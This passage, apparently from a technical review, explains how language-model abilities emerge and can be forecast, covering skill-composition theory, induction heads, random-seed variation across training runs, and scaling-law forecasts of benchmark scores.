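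For text, *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) reached a less dramatic conclusion. Arora and Goyal assume that understanding a passage takes several skills, drawn at random from a large set. They define competence at a skill as the share of questions a model gets right about passages that require that skill, so a model can be partly competent. They derive a minimum level of competence from the scaling laws instead of multiplying separate success rates.

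Arora and Goyal prove that if a tenfold increase in parameters and data halves the removable loss, the minimum performance they can guarantee on pairs of skills rises to the earlier minimum for single skills. Another tenfold increase brings sets of four skills to the same level. Combined abilities lag behind single ones but improve gradually, which they call "slow emergence".

Arora and Goyal's result also suggests that models can do more than memorise. With 10,000 skills, there are about 400 trillion possible sets of four, far more than the 15 trillion or so tokens in Llama 3.1's training text. A model that can handle even a tenth of these sets must combine skills in ways it has never seen. But the proof assumes that a model's wrong answers closely track its removable loss, and they did not test this on real models.

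Performance on a combined task can also improve in visible stages. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained a network on tasks that each combined two parities. The answer was 0 if both parities were 1, and 1 otherwise. A network that has learned only one parity can determine the answer when that parity is 0, which is half the time, and has to guess otherwise. In their example, the loss dropped to about half a bit and stayed there until the network learned the other parity, then fell to nearly zero.

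### Whether real skills are separate and all-or-nothing

If some skills build on others, frequency alone can't determine the order of learning. Minniti and colleagues propose that the time to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty, given what the network has already learned, divided by its frequency. They tested this with pairs of simple and combined tasks. When the combined tasks were only 1.1 times as common as the simple ones, the network learned the simple ones first. When they were five times as common, it learned most of the combined ones first, apparently by a direct route that didn't use the simpler skill. A network can therefore learn the same tasks in different orders, depending on the data. They have not yet tested their theory on natural language.

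Real language models seem to learn in a fairly stable order. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters, on 91 small tasks over up to a trillion tokens of training. One task was turning "run" into "running", and another was turning it into "RUNNING". Between pairs of models, the order in which tasks reached a fixed accuracy had an average correlation of 0.81, where 1 means the same order. The models learned copying first and multi-step arithmetic late, and they usually learned a task that combined simpler ones after those simpler tasks.

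This result fits a theory in which skills depend on one another, but some of it would appear even if they didn't, because the combined task requires getting both steps right. If errors are independent, a model that gets each of two steps right 85% of the time gets both right only about 72% of the time, so it reaches 80% on the combined task later than on either part. The order in which models learned the tasks was consistent when the researchers used fixed accuracy levels, but not when they measured progress relative to each model's own best score. The checkpoints were also about 20 billion tokens apart, which is too far apart to show much about how suddenly the models learned each task.

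Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete. The assumption is hard to refute from loss curves alone, because one can always describe a smooth curve as the sum of many small quanta. They concede that treating scaling as a smooth process may be simpler.

Looking inside the network provides a more direct test. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained transformers on ten tasks with known algorithms, including the addition of 16-bit binary numbers. On the addition task, the loss barely changed over a wide range of training computation and then fell almost to zero. But probes could already detect the carries for the lowest digits while the loss was still flat, so the network had begun to build part of what it needed well before its answers improved. Removing the information about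 carries from a network that had learned to add raised its loss from almost zero to 0.03, while removing a random direction had almost no effect.

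## What changes inside a model when an ability appears, and the role of chance

Naidu and colleagues could look for carries inside their network because they already knew how to add binary numbers. Nobody has a comparable description of how to predict ordinary text, but researchers have found a few small mechanisms in language models and tracked how they form. The best known is the induction head, which forms quickly and early in training. Repeating the same training with different random seeds also shows that chance can determine whether and when a model learns an ability.

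### How an induction head works

For each token, an attention head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the ones before it, and draws information from them in proportion. These weights are the head's attention pattern. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, give the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", after which the model should predict "sat". Two heads in different layers work together:

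1. In an earlier layer, one head puts nearly all its weight on the token just before the current one and copies information about it. The list of numbers for "sat" then includes the fact that "cat" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the second "cat", with this information at every earlier position. It finds a match at "sat" and puts most of its weight there.
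3. The induction head copies "sat" to its output, which raises the score for "sat" as the next token.

After a program adds "sat" to the text, the same steps make "on" more probable, then "the", so the model can repeat a whole sentence. The method works for any tokens, including random strings that never occurred in training, so it doesn't depend on a stored list of word pairs. It normally needs two layers, because the position of "sat" holds no information about the preceding word until the first head copies it there.

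### The link to in-context learning

Induction heads give a model a simple way to learn from its prompt. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic asked how much of in-context learning these heads explain. They measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's loss at the 50th token of a text and its loss at the 500th. They followed 34 models through one training run each.

In every model with more than one layer, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, typically between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the true token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a text as near the start. The final difference was about the same for small and large models. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the change affected enough tokens to be visible as a small bump in the average loss.

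Predictions for individual tokens changed as one would expect. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Induction heads and in-context learning may appear together because they have a common cause. For example, the models might have learned at that point to combine attention heads across layers in general, with induction heads as only one result. Olsson and colleagues tested this with two interventions. First, they changed the architecture so that a head could match on the previous token without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper ones developed it sooner. Second, they removed individual heads from small trained models. In models with only attention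 layers, almost all the in-context learning depended on induction heads.

They rated their own evidence as follows:

| Models | That induction heads contribute | That they account for most in-context learning |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention layers only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, complete transformers | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large, up to 13 billion parameters | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

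The researchers did not remove attention heads from the large models, and had only about 15 checkpoints for each. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that copied random sequences and also did more abstract matching, including one that helped to translate between English, French and German. These examples make a wider role for such heads plausible, but the researchers chose them by hand.

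Their measure also doesn't test few-shot prompting. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites Yin and Steinhardt's finding that models use a different set of heads to learn from the solved examples. Induction heads may therefore explain little of how GPT-3 used the solved sums in its prompts.

A mechanism can form suddenly and still do so at a predictable time. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with different batch sizes B (the number of texts per update) and context lengths C (the number of tokens per text). The number of updates before induction heads formed closely followed

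U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

The formula gives about 2,800 updates with 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, and about 390 with 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens. Varying the number of parameters from 50 million to 7 billion made no significant difference, and three random seeds gave similar results. Other abilities are much less regular.

### Copying attention patterns from a later checkpoint

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using ten runs with different random seeds for each size. Most of the runs came from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025).

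In the main task, the prompt contained a string that began with 1 and ended with 9, then the same string without its last token. A run counted as having learned the task if the model gave "9" the highest probability. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, and others learned it at widely different times. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs succeeded. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average.

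The probability of "9" stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Probability is a continuous measure, so strict scoring can't explain the jump. The checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, so the jump could have taken up to 0.7% of the training run.

To find out what had changed, the researchers used a method called patching:

1. They took the first checkpoint that answered correctly and the one just before it.
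2. They ran the later checkpoint on the prompt and recorded the attention pattern of one head.
3. They ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt but made that head use the recorded pattern. They left all the parameters as they were.
4. They measured how much the probability of "9" rose, and repeated this for every head.
5. They then patched up to 16 of the most influential heads at once.

Patching these heads recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier checkpoint could nearly do the task once its heads drew on the right tokens. Patching more heads had a larger effect. Two of the heads had at first spread their attention almost evenly, but later showed the two patterns that make up an induction head, one for attending to the previous token and one for copying.

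This is causal evidence from models trained on ordinary text. However, the patch brought the ability forward by only one checkpoint, so the experiment doesn't show that the same patterns would have worked 50,000 steps earlier, when the rest of the network was less developed. The researchers also chose the 16 heads using the same prompt they used to measure the result.

They found similar jumps in three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. In most runs with 160 million parameters or fewer, the model never learned the last task.

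Each task was a single prompt, and the same model often learned similar prompts at different times. In a follow-up with several copying prompts, Baherwani and colleagues included only runs that solved all of them, which left seven of the ten largest models. The result that "all ten succeeded" therefore applies to one prompt, not to copying in general.

### Why it is hard to learn which tokens matter

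An attention pattern is sparse if nearly all the weight goes to a few tokens. Before training, a head spreads its weight almost evenly, so the one token that matters in a context of 1,000 gets about 0.1% of the weight, and the head's output comes almost entirely from the other 999.

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, analysed a simplified model that must learn which of T tokens is useful and how to use it. Let α be the attention weight on the useful token, which starts at 1/T, and w the strength of the computation that uses it, which starts at zero. At first, w grows at a rate proportional to α, while attention to the useful token grows at a rate proportional to α × w. This is the same feedback as in the two-weight network, so performance plateaus before improving suddenly.

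The plateau in this simplified model lasts about ten times as long when the context is ten times as long. In a small ordinary transformer, the same increase in context made the plateau about six times as long. Repeating the useful token in the context shortened the plateau because the repeated token got a larger share of the initial weight.

An induction head needs two sparse patterns, which makes long contexts harder still. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a simplified two-layer transformer to read a list of N labelled items and repeat the label of one of them. They proved that the time to form an induction head grows as N². The untrained first layer passes on only about 1/N of the information that the second layer needs, and the second layer's attention weight on the right label is also about 1/N. The learning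 signal is therefore proportional to 1/N², so doubling the length of the list makes learning take about four times as long.

Ordinary text seems easier. According to Aoyama and colleagues' formula, doubling the context length raises the number of tokens needed by only about 30% and lowers the number of updates. One likely reason is that longer passages contain more repeated phrases to learn from, many of them close together.

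Baherwani and colleagues tested the effect of sparsity on a task with a known pattern. They trained a transformer to turn a row of random bits into a second row, in which each bit gave the parity of a fixed set of bits in the first row, as in Michaud and colleagues' parity problems. With rows of 8 bits, the model could learn sets of any size. With 16 bits, sets of about half the bits were hardest to learn. With 32 bits, the model learned almost nothing within 10,000 steps unless each set contained one bit or all of them.

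The hardest patterns were therefore those of intermediate density, probably in part because there are more possible sets of bits at that density. There are 16 ways to choose one bit out of 16, 560 ways to choose three and 12,870 ways to choose eight. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 bits out of 32.

The researchers then added a bonus to the attention scores of the right bits. A network that had made almost no progress in 10,000 steps now learned the task in under 1,000, so finding the right bits had been the main obstacle. In another task, each cell in a row depended on only three neighbouring cells in the previous row. The model still made no progress on rows of 512 cells without the bonus, but with it the plateau lasted only about 100 steps.

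Giving the network more attention heads also helped, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the right pattern. Having more heads could be one reason larger Pythia models learn earlier, but these models also have more layers and use more numbers to represent each token. Baherwani and colleagues didn't separate these effects in Pythia.

### Successes and failures among models of the same size

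Ten runs are too few to show how results are distributed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, first posted in 2025, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers at each size with 200 random seeds on addition and 250 on counting. The addition models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested on adding 40-digit numbers. They wrote the digits in reverse order, with markers showing which digits belonged together.

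At many sizes the results formed two groups, one with high accuracy on the longer sums and one with low accuracy. Few runs fell in between. Models that had learned to add the numbers in their training data could thus have learned methods that worked very differently on longer ones. (In grokking, a single network moves from one solution to another late in training, whereas these runs ended with different solutions.)

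Exact-match scoring might have created the two groups, so Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous measure. For each sum, they took the highest loss on any digit, because an average over 40 digits would hide a rare mistake. The results still formed two groups, so exact-match scoring did not cause the split.

Successful runs first appeared abruptly, at three layers in one series of models and at two attention heads per layer in another, which suggests a real minimum size. But success became the most common result only in larger models, so someone who trained one model of each size would probably overestimate the minimum.

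Larger models were not always more likely to succeed. On the counting task, the average score fell over a range of sizes as models got wider, then rose again. Fewer runs succeeded in that range, but the scores of successful runs kept improving with width.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues partly restarted existing ones. They took Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random numbers, and trained the whole model again on a mixture of news and MMLU exam questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture:

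| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | Results across 80 restarts |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most close to 0% correct |
| 10% | One group close to 0%, another at 25% or more |
| More than 20% | All at about 25% or more |

With the 10% mixture, the loss on the correct answers also formed separate groups, while the general training loss formed a single smooth group. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 consistently scored about 25% or more on the same mixture.

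Many of the "successful" restarts did no better than guessing, so they had learned little more than to answer with one of the four letters, which the failed restarts had not learned. The experiment mainly shows that chance determined whether a model learned the answer format, and it is weaker evidence about the knowledge that MMLU is meant to test.

The format can also greatly affect scores in ordinary pretraining. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each. The models averaged 25.9% on MMLU when they had to choose a letter, but 37.5% when they were scored on the probabilities they gave to the full text of each answer. In a separate run with 13 billion parameters, the letter score jumped after about 800 billion tokens, on both accuracy and a continuous measure. Part of the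 threshold that Du and colleagues found on MMLU may therefore come from models learning to use the letters.

The restarts also shared most of their starting parameters, which came from one pretrained model. Their results show that relearning a format can succeed or fail by chance, but 80 complete pretraining runs might vary more or less than the restarts did.

Zhao and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on simple English sentences. The models had to turn statements such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into questions. The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary and gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The example questions in the training data fitted both rules. Most six-layer models learned the correct rule and scored 100% on sentences for which the two rules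 give different questions, but some scored 0%. Most three-layer models scored around 70%, so they followed neither rule consistently.

### How a gradual change in the odds looks like a jump

Suppose that a run either learns a task and scores 90%, or fails and scores 5%. The chance of success rises steadily with size. Two developers each train one model per size:

| Parameters | Chance of success | Average over many runs | First developer | Second developer |
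|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10% | 13.5% | 5% | 5% |
| 30 million | 30% | 30.5% | 5% | 90% |
| 100 million | 50% | 47.5% | 5% | 5% |
| 300 million | 70% | 64.5% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 billion | 90% | 81.5% | 90% | 90% |

Although nothing special happens at any of the five sizes, the first developer would conclude that the ability emerges between 100 and 300 million parameters, and the second would see it appear, disappear and come back. With these odds, a developer has a 57% chance of seeing one clean jump, which could come between any two neighbouring sizes, and a 41% chance of seeing the score fall at least once.

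Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in their addition models. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average score and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. This differs from the metric objection because each model here either has the ability or lacks it, and the probability of getting a model that has it changes smoothly.

Baherwani and colleagues' results suggest one way such odds could arise. If models of one size learn a task at random times, the chance of success is the chance that a run learns it before training ends. Larger models learn earlier on average, so more of them learn the task in time. More training might then let some failed runs succeed, though it wouldn't necessarily help a model that had settled on the wrong rule for forming questions.

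### Whether chance affects frontier models

Developers rarely repeat expensive training runs. *SPICE* (2026), a study of distributed pretraining, uses one seed for each configuration because of the cost, and cites several recent studies that do the same.

Chance usually seems to matter little for overall performance. Three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. Among Madaan and colleagues' ten models, which differed only in their starting parameters, the standard deviation of scores was below one percentage point on 11 of 13 benchmarks. The two exceptions were tests with only 100 and 164 questions. However, some of the other scores had little room to vary because they were close to zero or to what guessing would produce.

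Scores were less stable in *Physics of Language Models* (2025), which reports large differences on several benchmarks between eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when all the runs saw the data in the same order.

Average scores can also be stable across runs even when chance determines which skills each run learns. If a test had 1,000 questions, each requiring a different skill, and every run had an independent 90% chance of learning each skill, the runs would average 90%, with a standard deviation of only about one percentage point. But each run would lack about 100 skills, and any two runs would share only about ten of those gaps.

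Real models show some sign of this. Van der Wal and colleagues found that average accuracy was similar across most Pythia runs trained with different random seeds, apart from two unstable runs at 410 million parameters. On individual questions, agreement between runs was only about halfway between chance and perfect. Some disagreements may come from questions where two answers were almost equally probable, so they may not all reflect skills that one run had and another lacked.

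Larger models may be less subject to chance. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that late in training, large enough models trained from different seeds slowly became more alike again in their predictions, but the smallest models did not. All ten larger Pythia runs succeeded on the repetition prompt, which also fits this, although ten runs would all succeed about 11% of the time even if each had only an 80% chance of success.

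But even a frontier model could be small relative to a hard new task, so that some runs would learn it and others wouldn't, as happened with repetition in the smallest Pythia models. Nobody knows how often this happens. Madaan and colleagues' ten runs had 7 billion parameters each, while Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 has 400 times as many, and the tasks with the clearest splits were simple ones such as copying and adding. If a frontier model lacks an ability, a single run can't show whether the model was too small or the ability failed to appear by chance.

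## How well abilities can be forecast from smaller models

Someone planning a large model may want to forecast four different things about it:

1. its average score over a set of known benchmarks
2. its score on one particular task
3. the scale at which an ability that current models lack will appear
4. abilities that nobody has thought to test

Average performance across many tasks is usually the easiest to forecast, because errors on separate tasks partly cancel. If forecasts for 46 tasks each miss by about 5 percentage points in independent directions, the forecast for their average misses by about 0.7 points. A mistake that affects every task, such as a wrong forecast of the loss, would not cancel.

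### The forecasts for GPT-4

One of the two forecasts that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 in 2023 was of its final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run started, without using any partial results, and the final loss was very close to the prediction.

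The other was the forecast of programming scores on HumanEval described earlier, made from models with at most a thousandth of the computation. OpenAI assumed another power law:

average of −log(pass rate) = α/C^k

The pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, C is the training computation, and α and k are constants fitted to the smaller models' results.

Taking the logarithm of each pass rate before averaging makes early progress on hard problems visible. Suppose a model solves one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 1%, so its average pass rate is 45.5%. If a larger model solves the second problem in 2% of attempts, the average rises by only half a percentage point, but the average of −log(pass rate) falls from 2.36 to 2.01. However, the measure becomes infinite if a pass rate is zero, and a problem with a true pass rate of 1% has a 37% chance of going unsolved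 in 100 attempts. OpenAI therefore kept only problems that every model had solved at least once.

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, whose curve OpenAI published. The other forecasts were almost as good, except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. The trend held for groups of problems but not for every problem, since performance on a single problem sometimes got worse with scale. The method also could not predict when a model would start solving the 15 excluded problems.

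Simple extrapolation would have failed on a task called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a past bet was worth taking. The right answer depends on the odds, so a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5 was a mistake even if the bettor won. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the solved examples in the prompt include only bets whose outcomes matched the odds, but in the test question the outcome goes against the odds. The examples therefore fit both the correct rule and the cruder rule of judging a bet by its outcome.

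Earlier models had done worse on this task as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. One possible explanation is that the middle-sized models had become good enough to infer a rule from the examples but inferred the wrong one.

### From computation to a score

Forecasting a model's test score usually takes two steps. A scaling law predicts the loss from the planned computation, and a second curve, fitted to existing models, converts that loss into a score. The loss can be measured on general text or on the test's correct answers. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), Meta used the loss on correct answers for Llama 3 and converted it into accuracy with an S-shaped curve.

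Small errors in the first stage can grow in the second. Suppose the score is 1/(1 + e^(10(L − 2))), where L is the loss. If the forecast of L is wrong by 0.02, the predicted score is wrong by about 5 points where the curve is steepest, at 50%, but by only about 1 point near 95%. Any error in the shape of the second curve adds to this.

Krajewski and his co-authors, at Apple, therefore left out the loss and related the score directly to computation:

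−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of questions a model gets right, C is the training computation, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. The formula assumes a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, about 20 in the main experiments.

Suppose a model scores 30% at one computing budget and 50% at ten times that budget. Using natural logarithms, −log Q falls from 1.204 to 0.693, so a tenfold increase in computation multiplies it by 0.576, which corresponds to α = 0.24. Another tenfold increase would reduce −log Q to 0.399. Since e^−0.399 is about 0.67, the law predicts a score of 67% at a hundred times the original budget.

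| Computation, relative to the first model | −log Q | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.63 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 2.09 | 12% |
| 1 | 1.20 | 30% (measured) |
| 10 | 0.69 | 50% (measured) |
| 100 | 0.40 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 79% |

The score follows an S-shaped curve even though −log Q is a simple power law. The forecast is also sensitive to noise. If the second model had scored 48% or 52% instead of 50%, the prediction for a hundred times the computation would have been 64% or 70%.

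Multiple-choice tests need an adjustment because a model can score well above zero by guessing. Krajewski and colleagues replace the score Q with (Q − g)/(1 − g), where g is the score from guessing. On a test with four options, scores of 47.5% and 62.5% become 0.30 and 0.50. The law predicts 0.67 for the next tenfold increase, which converts back to a score of 75%.

The tests of the law used 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens. The law was fitted to runs that used at most 6 × 10²¹ operations, then used to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times that much computation. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. A more flexible formula, which allows the trend to bend, had an average error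 of 2.5 points, although it was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks.

In a separate comparison on the researchers' own data, the direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 or 4.7 for two-stage forecasts, depending on the second curve. This is good evidence that adding a stage can add error, but the researchers were testing their own method against their own versions of rival methods.

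The fit leaves out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because these scores are noisy. That improves forecasts for abilities that small models already have, but leaves no data to fit until an ability appears. The training text also matters. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4, a general web collection, instead of a mixture with code and mathematics, eight benchmarks still followed the law, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. A forecast made for one mixture may therefore be useless for another.

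A second version of the law has separate terms for parameters and data, like Chinchilla's formula for the loss but without a floor:

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

The formula from Krajewski and colleagues had an average error of 1.8 points on runs left out of the fit. It sets no floor on a model's error rate, which assumes that a large enough model could get everything right. Real benchmarks contain some ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys, so the researchers also give a version that caps accuracy below 100%.

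### Tasks with no clean trend

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found much less regularity. They re-examined Gadre and colleagues' published results for 46 tasks, and counted a task as predictable if its scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) met this criterion. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, varied too much, showed no trend or jumped.

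Part of the disagreement with Krajewski and colleagues comes from the definition of an irregular curve. Lourie and his co-authors counted S-shaped curves as irregular because they are hard to extrapolate, but the direct law is designed for such curves. Krajewski and colleagues also kept the training recipe fixed and left out scores near chance. The 39% shows that a developer can't assume a clean trend for a new task, but given these differences, it isn't an estimate of how many abilities anyone could ever forecast.

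Scores on the same benchmark can follow a clear trend in one study but not in another. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean trend in a second set of experiments. The two studies used different prompts, model designs and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues left out another benchmark, SIQA, because the testing software had contained wrong answers.

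Models trained on different collections have to be compared by their losses on the same text, and the choice of that text can also change the conclusion. On CoQA, the conversational question-answering test, models trained on the RedPajama collection seemed better than models trained on C4 at the same loss on web text. When researchers compared the models at the same loss on computer code instead, the order reversed. This is probably because RedPajama contains much more code than C4, so its models predict code better without necessarily being better at conversation.

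Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) note in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that Gadre and colleagues found single tasks hard to predict but saw clearer trends when they averaged dozens of benchmarks.

### When probability moves among the wrong answers

Schaeffer and his co-authors found that scores on multiple-choice tests are irregular partly because they depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. In the earlier example of Canberra and Sydney, the right answer became more probable, but the model got no better at choosing it because the wrong answer became more probable by just as much. Forecasting a model's choice therefore requires forecasting the probability of every serious wrong answer too.

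Researchers measured how closely results on each question correlated with training computation, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with computation above 0.75 on about 90% of questions. When they divided the probability of the right answer by the total for all the options, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Accuracy correlated with computation even less closely. The Brier score did not restore the stronger correlation, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

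The average probability of the wrong answers isn't enough to predict whether a model will choose the right one. If the right answer has a probability of 0.4 and three wrong answers have 0.2 each, the model chooses correctly. If one wrong answer has 0.6 and the other two have 0, it chooses incorrectly, though the average for the wrong answers is still 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong answer to each question separately, but that probability can vary by several orders of magnitude among models that give the right answer the same probability.

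Krajewski and colleagues nevertheless forecast accuracy on ARC Challenge to within 0.7 points. This is consistent with the earlier result, because average accuracy over a whole benchmark can follow a smooth curve even when accuracy on many individual questions doesn't. But a smooth curve for one set of models may not hold for a model trained on different text, which may make different wrong answers more likely.

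### Looking for an ability before it shows

If every existing model scores at chance, there is no trend in the scores to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get some information from such models. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task, can make an ability appear in models that are otherwise too weak to show it. More examples make it appear in weaker models. Their method works backwards from this effect:

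1. Take checkpoints of a small model that all score near chance when given a few examples in the prompt.
2. Fine-tune copies of each checkpoint on different numbers of examples, D.
3. For each D, find the pretraining loss at which the fine-tuned scores begin to rise.
4. Fit a curve to the way this turning point moves with D, and extend it down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

The score is B + A × max(E(D) − L, 0), where L is the pretraining loss before fine-tuning. The score stays at B until L falls below the turning point E(D), then rises linearly as L falls further. The turning point is E(D) = k(log D)^a + c, with k, a and c fitted to the results.

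The researchers tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted the curve using only checkpoints of the model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. The forecast turning point was within 0.1 of the true loss on all four tasks. They then removed the strongest checkpoints from the fit to see how early the method would still have worked:

| Task | How far ahead, in training computation |
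|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
| Judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

Under Chinchilla's corrected formula, a model with 13 billion parameters has a loss only about 0.1 lower than one with 3 billion, if both train on a trillion tokens. The allowed error of 0.1 is therefore roughly as large as the difference in loss between the smallest and largest models in the experiment, though many actual errors were much smaller.

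Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that they could not check. On APPS, a set of hard programming problems, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 2 solved only 0.16%. After fine-tuning the three available sizes of LLaMA 2, they predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. The forecast applies only to larger models trained on the same text. Much smaller models can reach the same ability if their training text includes more code.

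Snell and colleagues acknowledge that forecasting up to four times ahead falls far short of OpenAI's factor of 1,000. But OpenAI was forecasting performance on problems its smaller models could sometimes solve, which is much easier. Snell and colleagues also don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up the same internal change that would come with scale or brings out something the small model already has.

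Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, looked for early signs of ability without changing the model. They measured how well it predicted each next token in an expert's written solution. A model that can't solve a problem may still predict many of the right steps when given the text before them. The researchers combined ten measures, such as whether the expert's token was among the model's top five predictions, with eight ways of weighting the tokens to produce 80 proxy metrics, which stand in for the test score.

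A combination of the metrics was used to rank 18 existing reasoning models on tasks that had not been used to choose the metrics. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true order, compared with 0.54 for the best single metric and 0.36 for the loss on general text. In another experiment, the researchers used very small models to predict which of two training collections would produce the better billion-parameter model. They were right for more than 85% of pairs, using about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's computation.

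For forecasting future scores, they used checkpoints from the training of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They fitted curves to the first 80,000 steps and predicted scores on ten benchmarks after 1.4 million steps:

| Forecast from | Average error, in percentage points | Benchmarks with the smallest error |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy metrics | 2.4 | 5 |
| Loss on general text | 5.9 | 3 |
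| Computation | 5.5 | 2 |

The proxy metrics had the smallest average error mainly because they avoided the largest mistakes, such as the loss-based forecast's 13-point error on ARC Challenge. No metric was best in every case. All these forecasts concern one model as it trains, so they don't show that the method can predict a large model's scores from a small model's results. On harder reasoning tests, Patel and colleagues extrapolated the proxy metrics to about four times the computation but did not forecast the scores.

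### Limits drawn from thousands of existing models

Developers can also look at what others have achieved with a similar amount of computation. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) collects results from several thousand models, most of them already post-trained, on six benchmarks. For each amount of pretraining computation, it estimates the score that only 2% of models exceed, using an S-shaped curve that can level off but never fall.

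With 10²⁴ training operations, about three times as many as GPT-3 used, a very good team could get a model to score at most 83% on a test of following instructions and 42% on a set of graduate-level science questions. A typical model trained with that much computation would score lower.

The researchers fitted the limits to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the limit stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The clearest exception was a set of hard mathematics problems, where newer models kept exceeding the old limit. In a second analysis, which accounted for release dates, the limit for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the earliest date in the data to 94% at the latest, so a forecast based on the early models would have been badly wrong even for models of the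 same size.

These tests compared old and new models only at amounts of computation found in both groups. They show how well past results predict what the next developer with the same budget can achieve, but not how a model beyond the existing range will score. A new training method can also raise the limit in a way that earlier data gave no sign of.

### Equal loss and unequal abilities

Forecasts based on the loss would be more reliable if models with the same loss always had the same abilities. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found this to be nearly true for models trained on the same text. They compared the loss on training text with the loss on the right answers to benchmark questions across more than 6,000 checkpoints, and found that the two were related by smooth curves. Changing the model's size, context length or optimiser settings barely moved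 the curves, but changing the training text moved them a lot.

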